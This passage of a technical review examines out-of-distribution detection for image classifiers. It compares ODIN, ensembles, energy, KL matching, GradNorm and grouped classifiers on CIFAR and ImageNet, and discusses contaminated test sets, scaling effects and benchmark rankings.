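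Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the ensemble, so the detector needs only one forward pass per input. The simplest form trains the student only on the ensemble's averaged probabilities, not the members' separate predictions, so the student can't learn how much they disagree.

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) compared simple distillation, which trains a student model on the ensemble's average prediction, with teaching the student how the members' predictions are distributed. In the second method, the student outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible class probabilities. Simple distillation lost the ensemble's detection gains on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet but kept them on CIFAR-100. Distilling the distribution generally preserved the gains, and it matched the ensemble when the student also trained on auxiliary data.

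Ensemble members mostly agree on the images they trained on. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that reusing these images for distillation therefore gives the student little chance to learn where the members differ. It proposes a distillation method that makes the students differ more, which improved their uncertainty estimates.

These results make simple distillation a poor choice when the detector relies on mutual information. This matters less if averaged confidence works just as well, but the student's detection performance still needs to be tested separately, because the student can match the ensemble on familiar images without matching it on unfamiliar ones.

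### Testing disagreement on new data

The following check shows whether disagreement is worth using for a particular ensemble.

1. Collect familiar validation inputs that no member trained on, and several kinds of unfamiliar input. Run them through every member and save all the logits.
2. Calculate average entropy, predictive entropy, mutual information and average energy for each input. Mutual information is a better measure of disagreement than counting how many members choose different classes, since such a count is zero whenever they all choose the same one. It was the best of three disagreement measures for a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025).
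3. Measure AUROC and FPR95 separately for each kind of unfamiliar input. Include each member's own entropy and energy, to see whether the ensemble is worth its cost at all.
4. Sort all the inputs into about ten bins by average entropy. Within each bin, measure the AUROC of mutual information, counting an unfamiliar input with a higher value than a familiar one as correct. Average the results, giving more weight to bins with more pairs.
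5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with random resamples of the inputs, and again with one member left out each time. A lead that disappears when one member is missing isn't reliable.

The fourth step adapts Abe and colleagues' comparison at equal average uncertainty. It identifies cases where mutual information seems to be a good detector only because it rises with average entropy. Suppose 80% of familiar inputs have low average entropy and 20% have high, while the proportions are reversed for unfamiliar inputs. Mutual information is always higher in the high-entropy group, but within each group it has the same distribution for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Its overall AUROC is then 80%, but its AUROC within each group is 50%, so it provides no information about whether an input is familiar beyond what average entropy provides.

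If mutual information has the best overall results on most kinds of unfamiliar input, it is the right score. If it does worse overall but its AUROC within the bins is clearly above 50%, it is worth combining with average entropy. Predictive entropy is the simplest combination, because it is the sum of the two. A weighted sum may work better, but the weights need testing on a kind of input that wasn't used to choose them. If the AUROC within the bins is close to 50%, average entropy or average energy is the better choice. An AUROC well below 50% means that disagreement is higher on familiar inputs, so adding it would make detection worse.

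## Why methods built on small image sets did worse on ImageNet

Most of the good results for ODIN and Generalised ODIN come from classifiers with 10 or 100 classes and images 32 pixels wide. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, argue that methods developed on such small data sets, including ODIN, Generalised ODIN and deep ensembles, are "suboptimal in a large-scale setting". They tested ODIN on ImageNet, where it detected out-of-distribution inputs poorly, but they didn't test the other two.

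### From 50 classes to 1,000

Huang and Li first tested the softmax score. They trained a classifier on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 700 images of each, and tested the score on four collections of unfamiliar images. They repeated this with 200 classes, 300 classes and so on up to 1,000, and the average FPR95 rose from 17.34% to 76.94%.

A shortage of training data can't explain this, since the total grew from 35,000 images to 700,000. In a control experiment, Huang and Li kept the total at 35,000, so the number of images per class fell from 700 with 50 classes to 35 with 1,000. FPR95 rose faster than in the main experiment. On plant photographs from the iNaturalist collection, it rose by 56.7 points instead of 42.3, and on scenes from the Places collection it rose from 14.5% to 88.0%. But the control changes both the number of classes and the number of images per class, and a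 network learns a class less well from 35 images than from 700.

The network's features probably didn't cause the worse results. Huang and Li write that all their experiments use a feature extractor pretrained on all of ImageNet, and in their main experiments they retrained only the last layer. If they did the same here, the 50-class and 1,000-class detectors used identical features and differed only in the classes covered by the last layer.

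### Six detectors on four collections

For their main comparison, Huang and Li used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the same four OOD collections. One of these, Textures, consists of 5,640 pictures of surfaces and patterns. From the other three, they hand-picked categories that don't overlap with ImageNet's classes: 110 plant species from iNaturalist, and 50 kinds of scene from each of SUN and Places, mostly natural ones such as forests and icebergs. Objects from ImageNet's classes can still appear in such test images, a problem that *In or Out?* (2023) addresses.

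The table gives FPR95, with average AUROC in the last column.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 63.69% | 79.98% | 81.44% | 82.73% | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| ODIN | 62.69% | 71.67% | 76.27% | 81.31% | 72.99% | 82.56% |
| Energy | 64.91% | 65.33% | 73.02% | 80.87% | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34% | 88.43% | 89.75% | 52.23% | 81.69% | 62.02% |
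| KL matching | 27.36% | 67.52% | 72.61% | 49.70% | 54.30% | 83.82% |
| Grouped classifier | 9.28% | 40.63% | 49.54% | 60.43% | 39.97% | 90.11% |

ODIN improves on the softmax score by only four points here, far less than in Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. The ODIN row probably shows temperature scaling alone. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) report identical ODIN figures for the same kind of network in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. They set T to 1,000 and turned off the perturbation (ε = 0) because they found it brought no further improvement on ImageNet.

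The choice of network matters too. With a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 64.5% for the softmax score and 53.2% for ODIN. ODIN's advantage was nearly three times as large as with the 101-layer ResNet in the table, but ODIN still misclassified more than half of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

The Mahalanobis detector had done well on CIFAR, but its AUROC on iNaturalist was 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues suspect that estimating a normal distribution for each class becomes less workable with so many classes. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) couldn't get the method to run with 1,000 classes because their calculations kept producing invalid numbers.

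The grouped classifier is Huang and Li's own method. It sorts the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artefacts, and adds a class called "others" to each. Each group has its own softmax. During training, a picture of a dog is labelled with its breed in the animal group and with "others" in the remaining seven, so every training image also serves as an outlier for the groups it doesn't belong to. At test time, the detector uses the lowest probability of "others" across the eight groups. If the lowest is 0.05, in the animal group, the image is probably an animal and the detector accepts it. If even the lowest is 0.85, the image fits no group and the detector flags it.

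The grouped classifier requires training a new last layer, so the method isn't post-hoc. Its accuracy is 75.16%, compared with 75.20% for an ordinary last layer. Huang and Li needed 3.2 minutes to test 60,000 images with the grouped classifier, 3.1 minutes with the softmax score and 23.6 minutes with ODIN.

Generalised ODIN and deep ensembles have been tested with 200 ImageNet classes, a fifth of the full set. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Generalised ODIN's AUROC was slightly higher than the softmax score's on far-OOD images but clearly lower on near-OOD images. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, using the predictive entropy of five networks lowered average FPR95 by about four points, similar to ODIN's reduction in the table. Both results fit Huang and Li's claim that these methods help little at scale, but they don't show what happens with 1,000 classes.

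### How a detector can rank first and still detect poorly

An earlier comparison seems to contradict this. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) conclude that input perturbation and temperature scaling, the two parts of ODIN, work best on large data sets.

They trained an 18-layer ResNet on 500 of the ImageNet classes and another on 217 of the 434 scene classes in Places. Each network then faced three kinds of outlier: random noise, photographs from the other data set, and photographs of the classes left out of training. To avoid favouring any test set, they tuned every detector on Gaussian noise. The table gives AUROC for ordinarily trained networks. (OpenMax is a method that adjusts the class outputs according to how extreme an input's distance from the class average is.)

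| Training data | Outliers | Softmax score | ODIN | OpenMax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Noise | 97.6% | 100.0% | 85.5% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | Places | 82.3% | 90.6% | 79.2% | 59.2% |
| ImageNet | Left-out classes | 78.5% | 85.2% | 74.1% | 68.9% |
| Places | Noise | 75.8% | 88.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Places | ImageNet | 60.4% | 49.9% | 79.7% | 69.3% |
| Places | Left-out classes | 58.9% | 47.4% | 62.5% | 71.4% |

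On ImageNet, ODIN is clearly the best of these. On Places it is no better than guessing for either kind of photograph, so the paper's conclusion is too broad. The conclusion holds up better for networks that also trained on background images. With one such Places classifier, ODIN's AUROC rose to 91.2% on ImageNet photographs but was only 64.3% on the left-out scene classes. Roady and colleagues link the weak results to the Places classifier's accuracy, which was only 55%, compared with 78% for the ImageNet classifier.

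Huang and Li's results on ImageNet conflict with Roady and colleagues' much less than their conclusions do. Both studies tested the softmax score, ODIN and Mahalanobis, and in both ODIN had the highest average AUROC of the three. The methods that beat ODIN in Huang and Li's table, KL matching and the grouped classifier, weren't in Roady and colleagues' earlier comparison.

The other difference is the measure. Roady and colleagues don't report FPR95, and an AUROC of 85% sounds better than it is. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images both follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

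FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUROC of 85.2% then corresponds to an FPR95 of 57%. Real scores can be worse than this formula suggests. For ODIN in Huang and Li's table, it turns the AUROC of 82.56% into an FPR95 of 63%, ten points below the measured 73%.

Srivastava and colleagues tested several detectors on ImageNet-O, whose images trained classifiers tend to label confidently, and concluded that ODIN was the best. Yet its lowest false-positive rate across all the networks and settings they tried was 76.9%. They count outliers as the positive class, so catching 95% of the outliers required rejecting 76.9% of the familiar images. They tuned ODIN's settings on the outliers themselves, which should have made its result look better. The comparison also favoured ODIN because their energy detector used a network fine-tuned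 on TinyImageNet rather than the full ImageNet.

### More classes give more chances of a false match

At least five differences may explain why these methods did worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR. ImageNet has more classes, and more of them look alike. The ImageNet tests also use a different kind of outlier. On CIFAR, researchers often tuned detectors on the test collections, and some of the shrunken test images had artefacts that made them easy to spot.

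Only the first two can directly explain the rise from 17% to 77% in Huang and Li's class-count experiment, because the test images stayed the same and the softmax score has no settings to tune. No experiment described here has separated the effects of those two. Experiments have varied the kind of outlier on its own and, to some extent, the tuning and the artefacts.

The simplest explanation is that an unfamiliar image needs to resemble only one class to get a high score. Suppose each class has a 0.1% chance of wrongly matching a given outlier, and the matches are independent. With C classes, the chance of at least one false match is

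1 − (1 − 0.001)^C

This gives 1% for 10 classes, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

It is unrealistic to assume that classes match outliers independently. A fox that resembles one breed of dog usually resembles several, so the true chance of at least one match is lower than the formula gives. If all the classes matched exactly the same outliers, that chance would stay at 0.1% however many classes there were. The softmax also divides a fixed total among the classes, so a second match can lower the score instead of raising it. The formula shows why the number of classes could matter so much, but it can't predict a detection rate.

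Huang and Li's experiment fits this explanation, but their random draws changed the mix of classes as well as the number. ImageNet contains more than 100 breeds of dog, and a random 50 classes would include only about six of them. The full set is also more likely to contain something close to any given plant or landscape, so the same outliers become harder to detect as classes are added. Comparing 50 unrelated classes with 500 equally unrelated ones would better isolate the effect of number, and comparing 100 breeds of dog with 100 unrelated classes would test the effect of similarity.

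### Similar classes share probability

Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on the similarity between classes. An in-distribution image gets a low softmax score when the model divides the probability between two similar classes, as with the dog that resembled a cat. ImageNet has many more such classes than CIFAR-10.

In the invented example below, a familiar image of a dog has a logit of 15 for each of two breeds and 0 for the other 998 classes. An unfamiliar image has a logit of 10 for one class and 0 for the rest.

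| Score | Familiar dog | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.500 | 0.957 |
| Maximum logit | 15 | 10 |
| Negative energy, log Σ exp(zₖ) | 15.69 | 10.04 |
| Top logit minus mean logit | 14.97 | 9.99 |

Only the softmax score ranks the two images in the wrong order. Hendrycks and colleagues propose the maximum logit, which ignores the runner-up. Negative energy equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the softmax score, so the dog's split probability slightly raises its score. ODIN without the perturbation approximates the last row at a very large temperature.

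On CIFAR-10, replacing the softmax score with the maximum logit raised average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, the same change raised AUROC from 80% to 87% on Textures, from 75% to 77% on LSUN scenes and from 79% to 83% on Places photographs. A later version of *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* adds a test on photographs of unfamiliar species, where the maximum logit again beat the other baselines.

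The gain was larger on the data set with more lookalike classes, as the explanation predicts. But the maximum logit also keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards, so this could account for part of the gain. The benefit was also small on the hardest task. For a classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64% on 69 new kinds of scene. That classifier's average over all five tests rose by almost ten points, but much of this came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%.

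Hendrycks and colleagues' other score, KL matching, uses the way classes share probability. For each class k, it averages the softmax outputs of all validation images that the network assigns to that class. This average is a template dₖ showing how the network normally divides its probability when it predicts class k. The anomaly score for a new image with probabilities p is the distance from p to the nearest template.

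score = the smallest KL(p ‖ dₖ) over all classes k

Suppose the template for one dog breed assigns 0.55 to that breed, 0.43 to a similar breed and 0.02 to all other classes combined. A dog image that splits its probability equally between the two breeds has a divergence of only 0.028 from this template. An unfamiliar image might split its probability equally between fire engine and mushroom. If the fire engine template assigns 0.9 to fire engine and 0.001 to mushroom, the image's divergence from that template is 2.81. Both images have a softmax score of 0.5, but only the second has an abnormal split.

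KL matching is post-hoc because it needs no labels and no retraining. In Huang and Li's table, it had by far the best FPR95 of the post-hoc scores, mainly because of its results on iNaturalist and Textures. On Places, its AUROC was 76.5%, no better than the softmax score's 76.8%, and Hendrycks and colleagues also found no difference in AUROC on their Places photographs. The way a network normally shares probability among classes evidently helps to detect some outliers, but not every kind.

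The method also needs more computation as the number of classes grows. Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the computation grows with the square of the number of classes, because the method compares each image's probabilities with every template. This means a million terms per image for 1,000 classes and 100 million for 10,000.

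### What the choice of groups shows

The best evidence that similarity between classes matters comes from a test of the grouped classifier in which Huang and Li kept eight groups and changed only how they assigned classes to them.

| Last layer | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the softmax score | 76.96% |
| Eight random groups | 68.27% |
| Eight groups of classes with similar features | 58.81% |
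| Eight groups from the ImageNet taxonomy | 39.97% |

With the same number of groups and the same features, grouping related classes lowered FPR95 by 28 points compared with random grouping. If only the reduction from 1,000 class decisions to eight "others" decisions mattered, the three groupings should have done about equally well.

A likely reason is that random groups make the "others" class very hard to learn. One breed of dog may be in the first group and a nearly identical one in the second, so within the first group the network has to label one as a dog and the other as "others". When all the dogs are in one group, visible differences separate that group from everything else. Using too many groups causes the same problem. When Huang and Li split the taxonomy into 789 groups, many related classes were separated, and average FPR95 rose to 81.4%, worse than the plain softmax score.

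Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues found a similar benefit from grouping classes when they used a different score. Their score estimates whether the network learned a predicted pattern of probabilities in training. They retrained the last layers of the same pretrained network and tested them on 14 OOD collections. The average AUROC was 84.2% with grouped classes and 78.4% with an ordinary softmax.

### GradNorm and information that the softmax discards

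Huang and colleagues proposed GradNorm, a post-hoc score that measures how strongly training towards equal class probabilities would change the last layer's weights. For each input, GradNorm calculates the KL divergence between equal probabilities for all C classes and the softmax output, finds the gradient of this divergence with respect to those weights, and uses the gradient's size as the score. Unlike ODIN, it does not alter the input.

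At a temperature of 1, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of class j is pⱼ − 1/C. The weight that connects feature xᵢ to class j multiplies that feature, so its gradient is xᵢ(pⱼ − 1/C). Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes gives

score = (Σ |xᵢ|) × (Σ |pⱼ − 1/C|)

The first factor measures the size of the features and the second measures how far the probabilities are from equal. Both are available after an ordinary forward pass, so no backward pass is needed.

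The second factor can help test whether shared probability is the main problem. If a classifier with 1,000 classes moves from certainty about one class to an even split between two, the softmax score falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second factor falls only from 1.998 to 1.996. A score based on this factor alone is therefore barely lower for an image of a dog that resembles two breeds.

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
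|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| Size of the features only | 71.00% | 74.65% |
| Distance from equal probabilities only | 73.18% | 81.66% |
| GradNorm, the product of the two | 54.70% | 86.31% |

Removing nearly all of the softmax score's penalty for splitting probability between two classes lowered FPR95 by less than four points. Energy and ODIN, which also avoid most of that penalty, lowered it by six and four points on the same kind of network. Shared probability is therefore a flaw in the softmax score, but it can explain only a small part of the failure on this network. The grouped classifier's much larger improvement probably comes from what its last layer learned about the borders between groups.

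GradNorm also helps on small images, so its improvement on ImageNet is limited evidence about the effect of scale. With a 20-layer ResNet, Huang and colleagues found that GradNorm lowered average FPR95 by 32 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 22 on ImageNet. The softmax discards the size of the features regardless of the number of classes.

Network size also complicates the comparison. GradNorm's average FPR95 on ImageNet rose from 55.8% to 66.2% when Huang and colleagues made a 101-layer ResNet three times as wide. But Roady and colleagues found that detection generally improved along with accuracy as they enlarged their networks, and Huang and Li got better results with larger feature extractors. In ensembles, the members' predictions also differ less as the networks grow. Moving from CIFAR to ImageNet usually means using a larger network, so any of these effects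 can be mistaken for an effect of the data.

### The outliers on CIFAR were often easier

How well a method detects outliers depends on the kind of outlier. With the same weights and settings, ODIN's AUROC for Roady and colleagues' ImageNet network was 100.0% on noise, 90.6% on scenes and 85.2% on the left-out classes. Hsu and colleagues' DomainNet experiment also showed that a new style can be much easier to detect than a new class.

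This makes it misleading to compare ODIN's ImageNet results with its best CIFAR results. Huang and colleagues tested on both CIFAR and ImageNet, and used two of the OOD collections, Places and Textures, with both. The table gives FPR95.

| OOD images | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Softmax score | 70.1% | 87.6% | 81.4% |
| Places | ODIN | 45.9% | 82.6% | 76.3% |
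| Textures | Softmax score | 68.2% | 90.6% | 82.7% |
| Textures | ODIN | 52.8% | 89.9% | 81.3% |

Detection was worse on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes, so the number of classes can't fully explain the results. The comparison isn't well controlled, because the CIFAR networks had only 20 layers and the Places photographs covered different kinds of scene. But it does show that the small-image methods already failed on small images when the network was weak and the outliers were hard enough. ODIN's average FPR95 over all four OOD collections in each test was 73.4% on CIFAR-100 and 73.0% on ImageNet.

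### Tuning on the test collections

ODIN's original CIFAR results also benefited from tuning on images from each test collection. Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of their main comparison for this reason. When they combined ODIN with the maximum logit, average AUROC on ImageNet rose slightly, from 87.2% to 88.8%.

More tuning would probably not have improved ODIN much on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0 there because they found no benefit from the perturbation, and Srivastava and colleagues got poor results on ImageNet-O even after tuning on the outliers. On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues' results had usually been only slightly worse when they tuned on a different collection of outliers from the one they tested on.

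Tuning may still explain some failures. Roady and colleagues chose ODIN's settings using noise, and for their Places classifier ODIN reached 88.9% on noise but did worse than the softmax score on photographs. A perturbation that suits noise may not suit photographs of unfamiliar objects.

### Artefacts from making images small

Outliers for CIFAR classifiers have to be 32 pixels wide, and the method used to shrink a photograph can leave traces unrelated to its content. Keeping every eighth pixel in each direction reduces a 256-pixel image to 32 pixels, but it uses only one pixel in 64, so fine lines break up and edges become jagged. Averaging each 8-by-8 block gives a much smoother picture. If the familiar images are smooth and the outliers are jagged, a detector can do very well by picking up that difference instead of recognising what the images show.

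*CSI* (Tack and colleagues, 2020) reported this kind of artificial noise in the widely used shrunken LSUN and ImageNet test images and provided corrected versions. Techapanurak and colleagues found another such artefact, a black frame around the cropped images. They tested its effect separately, and removing it lowered ODIN's performance much more than that of their own method.

Huang and colleagues' CIFAR results suggest how much image preparation can matter. Their LSUN and Places collections both show scenes, but the LSUN images were small patches cut from larger photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, ODIN's FPR95 was 2.3% on the LSUN patches and 45.9% on Places. With CIFAR-100, it was 26.1% and 82.6%. A patch 32 pixels wide may contain only wall or sky, which makes it unlike a CIFAR image even without artefacts. Huang and Li resized all their test images, familiar and unfamiliar,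 to 480 by 480 pixels, which leaves a detector with fewer clues of this kind.

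## Judging a detector: test sets and current rankings

Artefacts made some of the CIFAR tests too easy. In many ImageNet tests, a large share of the supposedly unfamiliar photographs show one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so these tests count an error when a detector correctly accepts one of those photographs.

### What a fair test requires

1. None of the OOD images shows a class from the training data, even in the background.
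2. Near-OOD and far-OOD results appear separately, because an average can hide a loss on one behind a gain on the other.
3. The tuning images are separate from the test images, as in Shafaei and colleagues' procedure with three data sets.
4. All post-hoc detectors run on the same trained network. Otherwise a better network can pass for a better score.
5. The researchers train the network several times and report how much the results vary.

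Version 1.5 of the OpenOOD benchmark meets most of these conditions. For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks and ran every post-hoc detector on them. They tuned the detectors on images of classes that don't occur in the OOD test images. But the tuning images came from TinyImageNet for CIFAR and OpenImage-O for ImageNet, and both collections also supply test images, so the chosen settings may suit these collections better than others.

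Across the three CIFAR-10 networks, near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.25 points for the softmax score and 1.85 points for ODIN, so a one-point lead for ODIN in a single run would be little evidence that it is the better detector.

### Known classes among the OOD images

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet. They left out unclear cases and counted how many of the rest showed an ImageNet class.

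| Test set | Contents | Share showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes, as selected by Huang and Li | 59.5% |
| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | Classes from the full ImageNet collection, distant from the usual 1,000 | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | Classes from the full ImageNet collection, close to the usual 1,000 | 41.6% |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 25.6% |
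| ImageNet-O | Images that a trained ResNet labelled confidently | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs checked by human labellers | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | Plants, as selected by Huang and Li | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from the labels. Places has a "hayfield" category, for example, and ImageNet has a "hay" class. Others are visible only in the images, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky" or a zebra in one labelled "striped".

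The effect on FPR95 is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of test images that show a known class, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and f the share of truly OOD images that it accepts.

measured FPR95 = p × a + (1 − p) × f

An ideal detector would have f = 0 and accept 95% of the images with known classes. Its measured FPR95 on Places would still be 0.595 × 0.95, or 56.5%. Huang and Li's grouped classifier had a lower FPR95 on Places, 49.5%. If the estimate that 59.5% of these images show an ImageNet class is right, their detector must have rejected at least a sixth of those images, and these wrong rejections improved its score.

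Stronger networks are penalised most because they recognise more of the known objects. In one example, a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and relates them to each other, confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road. "Pole" is an ImageNet class, but the test counted this as a false acceptance. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and gave the image a low score, which the test counted as a correct rejection.

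Removing the contaminated images also widened the gaps between detectors. With a ViT on Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the softmax score and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively.

### A test set checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a clean test set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") in three steps. It contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. Thirty-five of the classes come from Species, and the rest come from collections of food, scenes, household objects and other photographs.

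1. They chose a candidate class and checked its definition against every ImageNet class. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan, for instance, because ImageNet's class lists "orangutan" among its names, even though its scientific name covers only the Bornean species.
2. They inspected every image themselves. To help them remember the 1,000 classes, the screen showed the five classes that a ViT considered most likely.
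3. They removed any image in which a known object was partly visible or might be, and any image that didn't show the OOD class, such as an animal's tracks.

Eleven detection scores were tested on NINCO with a wide range of networks, but ODIN, Generalised ODIN and deep ensembles were not included. The Mahalanobis detector gave the best single result, using a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes, but with other networks it was often worse than the alternatives. Only two types of score beat the softmax score fairly consistently. One was a version of the Mahalanobis distance that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, and the other used cosines between an image's features and the class averages. The cosine score is similar to DeConf-C but is applied to a network that is already trained.

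Even the best detector missed most images in some classes. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which the network confused with bagels.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made artificial images, such as plain black or white rectangles, and counted a detector as failing if it accepted more than 10% of any one kind. The Mahalanobis detector on a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, accepted every black, white and grey image. A covered or broken camera could produce such images, and an average score on natural photographs would not reveal this failure.

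Researchers now have more than one hand-checked test set for ImageNet. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO as a reliable benchmark and also lists ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Both sets consist of new classes, so they are of little use for testing how a detector handles sketches or corrupted photographs of known classes.

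### The three methods in OpenOOD

Only the first version of *OpenOOD* includes results for deep ensembles. The table gives AUROC figures from that version for CIFAR and from both versions for ImageNet.

| Training data | Version | OOD images | Softmax score | ODIN | Generalised ODIN | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Near | 86.9% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Far | 89.6% | 81.9% | 95.8% | 93.2% |
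| CIFAR-100 | 1 | Near | 80.1% | 79.8% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | Far | 77.6% | 78.5% | 86.0% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | 1.5 | Near | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.3% | Missing |
| ImageNet-200 | 1.5 | Far | 90.1% | 91.7% | 92.3% | Missing |
| ImageNet | 1 | Near | 69.3% | 73.2% | Missing | Missing |
| ImageNet | 1 | Far | 86.2% | 94.4% | Missing | Missing |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | Near | 76.0% | 74.8% | 70.8% | Missing |
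| ImageNet | 1.5 | Far | 85.2% | 89.5% | 85.5% | Missing |

On CIFAR, the ensemble is the best of the four detectors on near-OOD images, and Generalised ODIN is the best on far-OOD images. The ensemble raised classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.1% to 80.5%, while Generalised ODIN lowered it to 74.5%. ODIN does worse than the plain softmax score on CIFAR-10, by more than nine points on near-OOD images.

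All the version 1 figures come from single runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with three networks, ODIN's near-OOD AUROC rose from 77.5% to 82.9%, although the OOD images came from the same two collections. The softmax score still did better, at 88.0%. Generalised ODIN's results hardly changed, at 89.1% for near-OOD and 95.5% for far-OOD images.

With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Generalised ODIN loses its advantage even on far-OOD images, and on near-OOD images it is five points below the softmax score. Huang and Li's comparison had no such direct test at full scale. The test may be a little unfair to Generalised ODIN, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network for 30 epochs whenever they had no official version. They also ran the full ImageNet tests only once.

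ODIN beats the softmax score on near-OOD ImageNet images in version 1 but not in version 1.5. Version 1 counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD, but version 1.5 moved them to far-OOD and replaced them with SSB-hard and NINCO. Version 1 also included handwritten digits and street numbers as far-OOD images for ImageNet, which may explain why ODIN's far-OOD figure was so high.

The new near-OOD average gives SSB-hard the same weight as NINCO, so labelling errors in SSB-hard can distort it. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images show known classes, a detector that scores those images exactly like ImageNet test photographs will rank them correctly only half the time. Even with no other mistakes, its AUROC on SSB-hard would be 0.416 × 0.5 + 0.584, or about 79%, and its near-OOD average could not exceed 90%. Part of the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet may therefore come from images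 wrongly labelled as OOD.

*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) provides some of the missing ImageNet results, for ensembles of up to four 121-layer DenseNets with all 1,000 classes. The table gives FPR95 on four familiar test sets.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax score | 58.4% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
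| Two networks, softmax score | 54.7% | 68.8% | 70.7% | 64.1% | 64.6% |
| Four networks, softmax score | 53.4% | 68.5% | 70.5% | 63.4% | 63.9% |
| One network, ODIN | 53.3% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

An ensemble of four networks lowered the average by three points, and most of that came from adding the second network. ODIN on a single network lowered it by almost ten points. The comparison covers only one architecture, and two of the four test sets contain many known classes. On iNaturalist, the cleanest test set, ODIN did about as well as the ensemble.

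### Who leads now

No detector leads on every data set. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ASH was the best post-hoc method on ImageNet. It removes most of the smaller values among a network's features and adjusts the rest. Its AUROC was 78.2% on near-OOD images and 95.7% on far-OOD images, where ODIN was about six points lower. Training on altered and blended copies of the images raised ASH's results to 82.2% and 96.1%, the best in that comparison. On CIFAR-10, however, ASH reached only 75.3% and 78.5%, far below the softmax score.

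These rankings come from tests in which the familiar images look like the training images. When Zhang and colleagues also counted corrupted and restyled ImageNet photographs as familiar, the softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. Most of the other detectors also lost more than ten points. Huang and Li's grouped classifier lost the least on near-OOD images, where its AUROC fell from 72.9% to 66.2%.

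More recent work still follows this format. The 2026 supplement to *RankOOD* compares the method with 35 others and gives near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. Its main tables show only the baselines that ranked in the top five in at least one setting.

Websites that collect published results are less reliable. The June 2026 version of Wizwand's *far ood detection* ranks Generalised ODIN first for average far-OOD detection across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, with an AUROC of 91.17%. That is exactly the average of the three figures Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, so it isn't a new result. The site also lists the same number under a different group of data sets. It ranks ASH first for ImageNet-200 with 93.9%, although another method has 94.5% in Zhang and colleagues' table.

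### Choosing a network or choosing a score

All these comparisons use a handful of networks. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tests 525 public ImageNet classifiers at eleven levels of difficulty.

They took their OOD classes from ImageNet-21K, after removing the usual 1,000 classes, broader or narrower versions of them, and objects that normally appear with them, such as a pool table with a pool ball. They then set the levels for each classifier and detection score in four steps.

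1. Take 200 images of each OOD class, using 150 to estimate its difficulty and keeping 50 for the test.
2. Calculate the average score that the detector gives to the 150 images. A high average means that the detector finds the class hard to reject.
3. Sort all the classes by this average, and form every group of 1,000 neighbouring classes in the sorted list.
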